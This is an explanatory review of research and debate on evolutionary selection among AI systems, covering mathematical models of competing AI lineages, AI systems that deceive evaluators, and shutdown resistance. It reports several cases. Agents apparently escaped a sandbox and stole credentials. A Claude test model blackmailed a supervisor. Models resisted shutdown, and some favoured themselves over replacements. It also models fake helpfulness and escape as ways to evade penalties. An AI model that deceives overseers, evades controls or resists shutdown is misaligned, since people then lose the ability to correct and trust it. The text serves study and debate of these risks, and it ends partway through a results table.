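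They also disagree about whether existing AI systems deceive people. Boudry argues that deception requires something that stands to benefit, as a moth's genes benefit when its wing pattern fools a bird. In his view, a deployed language model doesn't benefit in this way, because its spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He argues that it produces deceptive text for the same reason it can write a love letter, which is that its training data contains human-written examples of both.

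This may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but the claim that deception can't affect a model's spread is too strong. If a model exaggerates how well it has done a task and its users believe it, they may use the model more, and its maker may build the next version on it. Hendrycks's point that merely appearing useful helps a system spread applies here.

In his earlier post, Boudry cites evidence that competition has improved AI models' scores on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. He also says that laboratories always respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models. Both are good evidence that selection is acting against the deception that developers can see. But Ofria's programs also got better at passing his test, so better scores alone can't show whether hidden deception has declined as well.

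### If some AI systems go feral

Boudry and Friederich have always made their reassurance conditional. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for survival and resources over many generations. Such systems might resist being switched off as fiercely as animals resist being killed. Such competition could arise by accident, or someone could set it up deliberately. Boudry and Friederich mention an imaginary example by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army fills a walled jungle with millions of robots that fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to build more of their own kind.

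Boudry now considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral. He also accepts an argument by Müller and colleagues that trying to eradicate them could make them harder to eradicate, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million feral programs are loose on the internet, plus a thousand of a rarer type that is better at hiding. In each round of a clean-up, defenders delete 90% of the common type and 80% of the rare type. Each survivor then makes five copies of itself. The common type shrinks by 40% each round, while the rare type grows by 20%. After ten rounds, the clean-up looks successful because only about 12,000 programs remain, but half of them are now the type that hides well. If the defenders don't improve their methods, more than a million programs will be loose again by round 38.

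Boudry expects defences against feral AI to improve. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and he thinks obedient AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison is less convincing, because a parasite depends on its host for food and shelter, while an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would no longer depend on people.

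One of Boudry's readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. AI systems that escaped would likewise start with the traits people had selected. How long those traits lasted would depend on how much they hindered the systems from spreading. For instance, an AI with a rule against copying itself would be at an immediate disadvantage to a version that had lost the rule.

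Boudry and Friederich also doubt that a self-improving AI would evolve blindly after escaping human control. They argue that it could choose its own successors by explicit criteria, and that a superintelligence would have little reason to submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. This is persuasive for a single AI, but if several are competing, none decides how many successors its rivals leave, so selection between their lineages continues.

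### Measuring how close an AI system is

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which one a given AI system belongs to. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess the whole system around a model for five properties:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances on its own
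- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist from one version to the next
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- whether rewards, benchmarks, popularity, market success or survival create selection pressure
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser, a cloud account or a robot.

The first four correspond roughly to copying, inheritance, variation and selection. The fifth determines how much the system could do with them. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has inheritance, variation and selection, but software written by people controls when a new agent starts. An ordinary chatbot with a memory and a browser might have inheritance and outside access but no way to produce a population.

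Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records so investigators could trace which prompts, memories and model components a system inherited. They would allow a release only if the system passed shutdown tests specified in advance and couldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each version would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke.

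These are mostly yes-or-no rules. They set no limit on selection pressure, and no number of generations of inherited change that would trigger stricter controls. They would still make some of the dispute easier to settle. Ofria, for instance, solved his problem only when he began comparing programs with their ancestors, which requires a record of each program's ancestry.

### Where the two sides agree and where they differ

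Both sides think that releasing self-replicating AI agents would be dangerous, and Boudry endorses a ban. Müller and colleagues go further and say that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete", according to their paper's press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such control would be hard to combine with open-weight models, which anyone can copy.

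Some of the disagreement is about how to weigh risks when acting under uncertainty, and more data about AI would not settle it. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also cause deaths, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. But he accepts that a risk of losing civilisation might justify giving up large benefits.

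The factual disagreements are about what decides which AI systems spread, whether tests can detect the traits that matter, and whether more capable systems are harder to control. Boudry's view would look much stronger if developers reliably found deception in testing and models that deceived people lost users as a result. Müller and colleagues' view would gain support if altered versions of open-weight models kept spreading because they evaded controls, even though the original developers had selected against evasion.

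They also disagree about how soon an ecosystem scenario could begin. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, but acknowledge that this ability is not yet a result of evolution. Boudry maintains that AI has always been totally domesticated. A reader of his essay objected that OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader said the agents stole credentials and spent a weekend moving the software that controlled the attack from one public service to another, without human intervention.

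The incident makes "total domestication" hard to defend if it means that AI systems always stay where their developers put them. But Boudry's criterion is control over reproduction. To become a feral population, the agents would also have had to keep making copies of themselves outside OpenAI's control, pass on differences that affected how many copies they left, and do so for many generations.

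## What mathematical models say about competing AI lineages

Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's argument lacks a model, and two have since appeared. In April 2026 Harris worked out which lineages win when AI systems design their own successors and people divide the computing power among them. In November Lo and Zhao, in their paper on coevolution, asked whether the winning lineages would have any reason to help people. Neither model is fitted to data from real AI systems, so the results show what follows from the models' assumptions, not how likely those assumptions are to hold.

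### Programs on a tree

Harris starts with one program that designs possible successors. These design successors of their own, and so on without end, forming a tree that only branches outwards. People can choose how much computing power to give the successors, but not which ones a program proposes. Harris uses this computing power to measure fitness, so if a program has a fitness of 2, its successors together get twice as much as it had. A program that never produces a working successor has a fitness of zero, however good it is at everything else.

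Suppose one lineage has a fitness of 1.2 in every generation, while another alternates between 2.0 and 0.6. The second has a higher average fitness, 1.3, but grows more slowly over time because growth multiplies across generations. Over two generations, the first lineage grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 and the second by 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2. If they start equal and the alternating lineage has its good generation first, it is ahead after the first, third and fifth generations. The steady lineage is always ahead from the sixth generation on, and has 97% of the computing power after 40.

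Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean of the lineage's fitness over time, which is 1.2 for the steady lineage and about 1.095 for the alternating one.

Within a single generation, a lineage's growth depends on the ordinary average of its members' fitness. In a hypothetical third lineage, every program divides its successors' computing power equally between one with a fitness of 2.0 and one with 0.6. Good and bad results now occur in the same generation instead of alternating, so the lineage grows by a factor of 1.3 every generation and outgrows the steady one. Variation in fitness slows a lineage when it affects all the members at once, but not when it averages out among them.

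The exponent describes a program's whole future rather than its present success. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and every program has two successors, one fitter and one less fit. Fitness changes by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. A lineage whose fitness rises every time approaches a fitness of 2. If its fitness instead falls to 0.5 in the first generation, it can never get above 1, even if every later step is an improvement. In the long run, any lineage whose fitness has ever fallen keeps only a negligible share of the population.

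### Why fitness need not rise

Fisher's theorem doesn't apply here, because successors don't have to match their parents. If even the best successor of each program is 10% less fit than its parent, selection among the successors can't stop fitness from falling.

Keeping old versions as candidates helps. Suppose every program gives at least a fixed share, η, of its successors' computing power to programs as fit as itself. Harris proves that the population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness any program can reach. If η is 10% and the highest fitness is 2, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.2, and mean fitness can still rise and fall forever.

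A stronger assumption, η-locking, does guarantee improvement. Every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which is exactly as fit as the original and designs only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness approaches that limit and the locked copies take over.

The locked copies take over because redesign is a disadvantage to a program that already has the highest possible fitness. Suppose that fitness is 2 and η is 1%. An unlocked program with this fitness gives 1% of its successors' computing power to locked copies, so the unlocked part of its lineage grows by a factor of at most 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 per generation, while the locked copies double. Even if every redesign works perfectly, the unlocked programs fall to half of the population after 69 generations and to 1% after about 460.

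Selection in this model therefore nearly ends self-improvement. A shrinking minority of unlocked programs can keep finding better designs, and each better design produces locked copies that overtake the older locked copies. In Harris's equations, the minority never disappears completely, because the equations track proportions rather than whole programs. In a real population of a million, the unlocked share in the example above would amount to less than one program after about 1,400 generations.

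The takeover also requires a copy to stay as fit as its original forever. Commercial software rarely does, because even a perfect copy becomes outdated, and few people will pay to run a ten-year-old program.

If fitness has no upper limit, even η-locking allows large numbers of failures. A new program may be so much fitter than anything before it that its successors far outnumber all the older locked copies. If 98% of those successors don't work, most of the population is useless at that moment, even though the mean fitness is enormous. Harris therefore suggests keeping fitness bounded. One way would be to cap the computing power that any one program's successors receive.

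High fitness may also not benefit people. If the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with their fitness and has a lower limit, it settles at its value for the fittest programs, which could be low. This guarantee fails if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, because even when 99.99% of a million programs are close to the maximum fitness, 100 others are still running.

### Selection for deceiving evaluators

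Harris considers a case where people talk to the programs and give more computing power to those that seem useful. He treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the evaluators. He also assumes that a deceptive program is as good as an honest one at designing capable successors. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, selection drives both parts to their maximum.

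If capability can add up to 1.5 to a program's growth factor and deception up to 0.5, the best honest programs multiply by 1.5 each generation and the best deceptive ones by 2.0. If they start in equal numbers, the deceptive programs outnumber the honest ones by nearly 18 to 1 after ten generations. With a smaller bonus for deception, they still come to dominate, but more slowly. If deception adds at most 0.05, the ratio reaches 1,000 to 1 after about 210 generations.

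Boudry argued that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people. Much depends on that claim, because in Harris's model any fitness gain from deception is enough for selection to favor it. But this result assumes that deception doesn't reduce fitness in other ways. If a trick adds 0.05 to fitness but uses effort that would have added 0.10 through capability, selection removes it.

An experiment with bidding agents offers some evidence that misleading an evaluator helps an agent win contracts. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models competed for contracts, and another model played the client and saw only what the bidders claimed about themselves. Each agent then reviewed its performance and rewrote its own instructions. In the setting that allowed deception, the Qwen model won 12% of contracts before the rewrite and 56% afterwards, and more of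 its messages contained false claims. Better-written bids may explain part of the gain. The agents also rewrote their instructions only once, and most had made false claims from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen over many generations.

Harris proposes replacing human judgment with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove the advantage of fooling people, but he accepts that selection could still favour programs that game the criterion. The agent that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers was scored automatically. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the AI-testing organisation METR, found that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident put much of their effort into understanding or manipulating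 the system that scored them.

A score can also mislead without any tampering. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates AI models that each hold a set of "beliefs", and every belief has a test score and a true value to the world. A belief counted as deceptive if it was harmful but scored well. When scores matched true value perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. When scores were unrelated to true value, a quarter of the beliefs in the pool were deceptive, and selection raised that share to about 35%.

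In another version, the beliefs came in three clusters: good and high-scoring, nearly neutral and low-scoring, and harmful and high-scoring. The harmful cluster supplied only 10% of the pool, but 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Selection eliminated the neutral beliefs but not the harmful ones, because they scored high like the good ones. Stricter selection by the same test hardly changed the outcome. Deception fell significantly while test scores stayed high only when Eicher combined mutation with evaluators that improved and tests that changed over time.

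### Helping people as insurance

In Harris's model, people decide which programs get computing power, but the programs don't affect people. In Lo and Zhao's model, each side affects the other. Their lineages consist of many instances, each using a fixed amount of computing power. An instance can put all its resources into producing more instances, or it can devote a fraction *c* of them to a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the first option self-directed behaviour and the second aligned behaviour. These labels describe an instance's behaviour, not its goals. Each lineage inherits its share of helping instances.

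Helping people in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals. If its work makes people richer and they buy more computers, rival lineages can run on those computers too. The helpful lineage gains an advantage only if people treat it better than its rivals.

In the model, instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a software fault or a power shortage can stop all of them together. Such a shock occurs with probability *p* in each generation, and the instances then leave successors only if people restore them. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target helpful instances.

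Suppose shocks come in 5% of generations, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, people target perfectly, and no lineage can restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A lineage in which every instance helps survives shocks but gives up 10% of its resources in the generations without them. A lineage in which half of the instances help does best in the long run. It suffers more in a shock than the lineage of constant helpers but still outgrows it by about 1.7% per generation, because shocks are rare. Helping works like insurance, and this level of helping maximises the lineage's geometric mean growth.

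People can also reward helpful instances with data, hardware or money in normal generations. If the reward makes up for what an instance loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps, even without shocks. For example, if helping reduces an instance's output by 10% and people identify helpful instances with 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of normal output is enough.

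### Two thresholds

Without such rewards, and with targeting better than a coin toss, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1)

Here *h* is people's capacity to restore an instance, and *a* is the lineage's own capacity to do so. No instances help if the result is negative, and all of them help if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second reduces the result to account for the rescues that people waste on self-directed instances, and the third to account for the lineage's ability to rescue itself.

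Helping disappears if people's targeting is too inaccurate, even from a lineage that can't restore itself at all. It also disappears if the lineage is too good at restoring itself, even when people target perfectly. The table gives both thresholds for a helping cost of 10%.

| Chance of a shock per generation | Largest share of instances that help | Targeting accuracy needed if the lineage can't restore itself | Self-restoration, relative to people's capacity, at which helping ends |
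|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Moderate weaknesses also add up. If shocks occur in 5% of generations, accuracy is 95%, and AI systems can restore themselves at 20% of people's capacity, only about 24% of instances help. In this model, making AI systems more reliable perversely makes them less likely to help, because a lineage that rarely fails gains little from being on good terms with its rescuers.

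### How the incentive to help can disappear

A lineage can put resources into its own backups instead of into helping people. If people target their rescues with 95% accuracy and restore one successor for each instance they rescue, and helping takes 10% of a lineage's resources, then each unit put into helping yields nine units of extra restoration. Once a unit put into backups yields more than nine, selection abruptly switches to favouring lineages that stop helping altogether and rely on their own backups.

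Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, doubling the population halves the help available to each one. If the population can keep growing without human help, helping eventually disappears for good. Otherwise, shocks keep reducing the population, and helping can return.

People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and the benefits of helpful AI may reach everyone, including those who don't check. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait and find that it dies out if everyone shares the benefits equally. It can spread only if those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people already check. But 25 to 120 AI generations could pass within one human generation, so laws and company policies would probably matter long before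 inheritance did.

Selection can also favour some help for people, but too little to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and have no upper limit, more than half of the AI instances must help for their net effect on human population growth to be positive. In the table above, selection supports help from at most 20% of instances when the chance of shocks is 2%. At that level, human numbers fall towards zero if the AI population can outgrow the human population without human help.

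In this model, an AI population that depends entirely on people to restore it can't eliminate them. As the number of people falls, they have less capacity to rescue AIs, so the next shocks shrink the AI population until the human population recovers.

Chance can decide the outcome when AI lineages can restore themselves. In 52% of 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, enough AI instances came to help people within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth. One of these successful runs had five shocks in the first human generation. A run that went badly for people had only one shock in that generation, so the AI population grew quickly before people had built up much capacity for rescue.

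Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameter values from wide ranges, assuming no self-restoration. Only 2.4% produced enough help to sustain the human population. Adding a reward in normal times, worth 20% of an instance's output, raised this to 36.4%. Nobody knows the realistic ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities, but they suggest that rewarding good work is a much stronger incentive than promising rescue.

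### When penalties backfire

At present, people can refuse to run a system. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that gives a system fewer successors if evaluators judge it to be self-directed. A system might respond by actually helping, pretending to help, carrying on as before, or copying itself somewhere people don't control.

The paper's example has no shocks or rewards, and evaluators misjudge 10% of helpful systems and 10% of openly self-directed ones. Helping uses 10% of a system's resources, faking uses 15% and escaping uses 20%. The table shows how many successors each kind leaves, compared with a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

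| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful systems do best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-directed systems, and a stronger one favours fakes because evaluators mistakenly punish some helpful systems but, by assumption, never catch a fake. If the error rate rises to 20%, the useful range narrows to between 16% and 28%. At 30%, no penalty works. Penalties also fail if faking takes less effort than helping, so people would gain more from making fakes harder to produce than from punishing more severely.

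Helpfulness that people establish through penalties may not last once the penalties end. If people also stop distinguishing between helpful and self-directed systems, and helpful systems leave 5% fewer descendants per generation, the ratio of helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of what it was after 50 AI generations, or about one human generation.

If people continue to favour helpful systems, the share of instances that help can fall too slowly for people to notice. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations per human generation, at least 87% of instances on average still helped during the first human generation after controls ended, but the long-run shares were between 20% and 48%. It typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to get close to those shares. Recovery can also be slow because selection takes a long time to spread a type that has become rare, as in Lo and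 Zhao's comparison of adaptation speeds.

### What the models leave out

Harris's result that fitness need not rise is safe from most objections, because one counterexample is enough to prove it. His other results depend on several simplifications:

- Lineages don't communicate, cooperate or attack one another. The takeover results need this, because a slower lineage that could sabotage a faster one might win.
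- Programs can't merge or borrow code. If they could, a good idea might outlive the lineage that produced it, and a lineage exponent would no longer measure everything a program contributed to the future.
- Programs and evaluators don't adapt to each other. Evaluators who learned to recognise a trick would shrink the bonus for deception, while programs that studied their evaluators might find new tricks.

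Lo and Zhao's results have different weak points:

- Instances of a lineage decide independently whether to help. If they all act together, selection favours either full helping or none. With shocks in 5% of generations, a 10% cost and perfect targeting, helping then ends when self-restoration reaches 16% of people's capacity, not 53%.
- AI populations usually adjust at once to the share of helping that selection favours. The predictions about which population survives depend on this, because human numbers could change a great deal while a real AI population was still adjusting.
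- The model has no economy, companies or governments. The predicted human decline depends on the assumed effects of AI on human population growth, and the loss of careful targeting might not happen if everyone had to share its cost.
- AI systems don't plan ahead. A system that expected controls to end could help until then and stop afterwards, which would make the decline in helping much faster than the simulations suggest.

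The numerical thresholds also depend on how often shared failures occur. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that destroy every instance except those someone restores, so there is no way yet to tell which row of the threshold table, if any, describes real AI systems.

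## Whether self-preservation must be built in

Selection can spread a tendency to resist shutdown only after some AI system has acquired it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people need not expect this tendency to appear by accident. They wrote that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct" because they never went through natural selection. In their view, intelligence does not come with its own goals, so an intelligent machine can serve whatever goals people give it.

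Zador and LeCun point out that orangutans and elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet orangutans live mostly alone and female elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. But it doesn't show that the same is true of a desire to survive, since both animals try hard to stay alive.

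Later defenders of the claim that self-preservation must be built in explain why animals have the instinct and machines lack it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that a living body falls apart unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself. Natural selection therefore gave animals internal warnings of danger, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill. A language model has no body to maintain and takes its goals from users' prompts.

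Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), thinks an AI would care about survival only if it were organised like a living body, with parts that depend on one another and could fail at any time. He imagines a robot whose skills fade if it doesn't use them, but which overheats if it uses them too much, so it might ask whether a task could wait until tomorrow.

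A system can act to stay running without caring about it, even if Di Paolo is right about what caring requires. For example, many web servers restart themselves after a crash, but people don't generally think the servers care about staying running.

### Fetching the coffee

Zador and LeCun accept that people will give AI systems goals, and the main argument against their view starts from that premise. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. He called such tendencies "drives", but he didn't mean feelings.

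The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. As *Instrumental succession* quotes him, some intermediate aims would make success more likely for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is one such aim because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Gaining resources is another.

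A system that has a goal and can plan may develop self-preservation without anyone building it in. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent will derive the goal of surviving even if nobody gives it that goal.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in the same article that people don't behave like this. Someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't accumulate the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them, though they do look both ways before crossing the road. How much self-protection a goal justifies depends on the danger and on how much effort the protection takes.

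### When avoiding shutdown pays

Suppose an AI has a single job, worth 1 if it finishes and 0 if it fails. If the AI leaves its off switch alone, there is a probability *q* that people will turn it off before it finishes. If it disables the switch, it will finish, but the effort reduces the value of the result by *c*. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 1 − *q* on average and disabling it is worth 1 − *c*, so disabling it is worth more whenever *c* is smaller than *q*.

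If the job takes a year and there is a 1% chance of shutdown each week, *q* is about 41%. For a five-minute job such as making coffee, the same weekly risk gives a *q* of about 1 in 200,000, so almost any effort spent on the switch is wasted. The table shows how other circumstances change the answer when disabling the switch takes effort worth 5% of the job's value.

| Situation | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it |
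|---|---|---|
| Year-long job | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Five-minute job | 0.999995 | 0.95 |
| Year-long job; half of all attempts to disable the switch fail and lead to immediate shutdown | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Year-long job; after a shutdown, another AI would finish the job 90% of the time | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Year-long job; the AI's goal counts resisting shutdown as a loss of 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Only the first case favours disabling the switch. But once someone announces that they are about to press it, *q* is close to 1, and even a short job like making coffee gives the AI a reason to interfere. Most shutdown experiments put a model in this position.

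In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry proposes a remedy like the one in the last row. He says designers should give a system's goals a time limit, make them subject to further instructions, and set the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

Boudry's rule works only if the system pursues the reward as written and the rule detects most resistance. In the year-long job, disabling the switch is again the better strategy if the chance of getting caught is below about 38%.

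*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the usual argument on the grounds that a request to shut down can also give the AI useful information. Suppose that carrying on would cause a disaster in one case in 1,000, and that the AI values finishing the job at 1 and a disaster at −100. Carrying on is then worth about 0.9 on average. Suppose also that people ask the AI to stop in 90% of the disaster cases and in 1% of the others. Once they ask, the chance of disaster rises to about 8%, and the average value of carrying on falls to about −7. The AI then has a strong reason to stop, provided that it cares about the disaster.

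Some critics think language models have no reason to preserve themselves because they have no final goal of their own. *Instrumental succession* compares them to a river, with users' goals passing through like water. Because the goals change from user to user, a lasting plan to survive is less likely. But each user's goal can still give the model a reason to avoid shutdown while the task lasts, so an AI could resist shutdown in every long task without carrying a wish to survive from one task to the next.

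Heylighen argues that instrumental convergence also fails because no computer could work out the consequences of every option in the real world, which is his version of the frame problem. But the AI in this example needs to foresee only one consequence, that it can't finish the job while switched off.

### What the theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about agents in simplified worlds with a fixed set of possible states. In many of these worlds, the best plan for most possible goals keeps options open, which shutdown would prevent. Suppose shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If the rewards for all ten are random, shutdown is best only one time in ten.

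The bias comes from the extra options. If staying on also led to just one state, random goals would favour shutdown half the time. In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave more choices open later, but he concluded that such biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly. Developers also don't pick goals at random, so counting possible goals doesn't show how likely a company is to produce each one.

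In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close this gap with a theorem about trained agents, which Thorstad describes. Training covers only some situations, so many reward functions could explain the same good performance. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of them. They consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or move to other states it did not encounter in training.

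Any reward function that favours shutdown can be changed by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another new state that the agent can keep returning to. The swapped function fits the training equally well, but it makes shutdown a worse choice if the agent gives enough weight to later rewards. When there are many such states, there are many reward functions against shutdown for each one in favour, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

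Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. In Thorstad's example, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Today's models apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly, so a model that has learned to stop when asked may also stop in an unfamiliar situation. Thorstad's objection is weaker if the model's training contained few requests to stop.

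The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about an agent that can cause or prevent the pressing of its own shutdown button. If the agent prefers what will happen while the button stays unpressed, it will prevent the press. If it prefers what will happen after a press, it will press the button itself. An AI that keeps switching itself off is also a failure, though this result is easy to overlook.

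One of the theorem's assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An AI that wants to respect people's requests can likewise prefer to keep running and still stop when someone asks.

Thorstad's broader complaint is that proponents of instrumental convergence consider one goal at a time. An AI might have many goals, and staying on could help with some but conflict with others, such as doing what people want. Anyone who predicts that an AI will resist shutdown therefore has to say which goals it has and how it weighs them. To predict that it will resist during a catastrophe, they also have to explain why the catastrophe wouldn't frustrate most of those goals.

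### Learning it from people

Language models learn from text written by people, who evolved through natural selection to want to stay alive, and that text includes many stories about machines that want the same. A model could therefore imitate self-preservation even if nobody designed it in and no selection among AI systems favoured it. Zador and LeCun's argument omits this possibility.

Anthropic believes that Claude picked up self-preserving behaviour from its training data. In a test of Claude 4, the model could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent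 on surviving. The Next Web (2026) gives examples of such text, including discussions of Skynet, the murderous defence system in the *Terminator* films.

Boudry also thinks Claude was continuing a story. In Human Progress, he points out that the emails steered the model towards blackmail, and that sympathetic colleagues mourned the planned shutdown as if it were the execution of a friend. He still wouldn't give such a model unrestricted access to his email, since a threat does the same damage whether or not the model is playing a part.

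Deliberate training can produce similar behaviour with simple examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single questions and answers. One question was "Are you alive?", and its answer explained that shutdown would lose accumulated context and leave work unfinished. When the models were tested in 36 scenarios, each a conversation of up to eight turns, the trained behaviour carried over. It was strongest when the training answers gave the model a personal stake in continuing, rather than just listing practical losses. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued for its own continuation but didn't refuse or deceive.

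Training that rewards finished tasks could produce self-preservation even if none of the training examples are about survival. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for each program it completes and never rewards it for stopping. An agent that works around a broken tool gets more reward than one that gives up. If a shutdown message later blocks its work, the agent may try to work around the message in the same way.

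### Tests of shutdown

Thorstad describes what he considers the most comprehensive test so far of whether models resist shutdown. Researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The three most capable models kept answering problems in roughly nine out of ten runs.

The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, so the models were partly following instructions when they carried on. When told to allow the shutdown, two of the three models almost stopped resisting, but the third still resisted in most runs. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, the third model resisted in only about one run in fifty.

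Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further by telling three leading models how to carry out the shutdown, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had a survival instinct, they should have resisted this more strongly than an ordinary shutdown.

These results don't prove that the models had no reason of their own to stay on. A model could recognise that shutdown would interfere with its task and still give more weight to a direct order. It would then obey the order while still having a reason to stay on. Developers also can't write an order against every harmful act that might help a model finish a task.

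Hinton's favourite example has a similar problem. He told an audience in London that a chatbot had copied itself to another server after learning that a new version would replace it. Quanta Magazine found that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation behind the test, had instructed the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. A company email then said that the replacement would end this work. The test shows that a model can pursue an extreme goal it is given, but it can't show that the model wanted to survive.

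Models can behave riskily even when the prompt does not suggest the harmful act. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers threatened models' survival and gave them a list of possible actions. The models behaved riskily at a comparable rate when the researchers removed particular actions or the whole list. The threat remained in the prompt, however, so the models may still have been imitating a familiar story.

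### A test of replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace its current AI system with a new one that scored slightly higher on average. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the new one. The researchers used this test instead of asking models whether they wanted to survive, because safety training may teach them to deny it.

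A consistent model would give the same answer in both roles. Thirteen of the 23 models instead favoured whichever system they were playing more than 40% of the time. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2. A model choosing at random would favour its own system in both roles 25% of the time, but it would also favour the other system in both roles 25% of the time. The tested models very rarely did the latter, so random answers can't explain the high rates.

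The bias was greatest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. Models playing the current system often invented switching costs, which they dismissed when they played the new one. Migliarini and colleagues also had each model judge the cases as an outsider. For the most biased models, the outsider's verdicts agreed much more with the new system's than with the current system's. Some caution about switching was reasonable, though, since the outsider often kept the current system too when the gap was small.

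The researchers then added sentences to the instructions for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, only one of which reasons at length before answering. The table shows how often each version favoured itself in both roles.

| Added to the instructions | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
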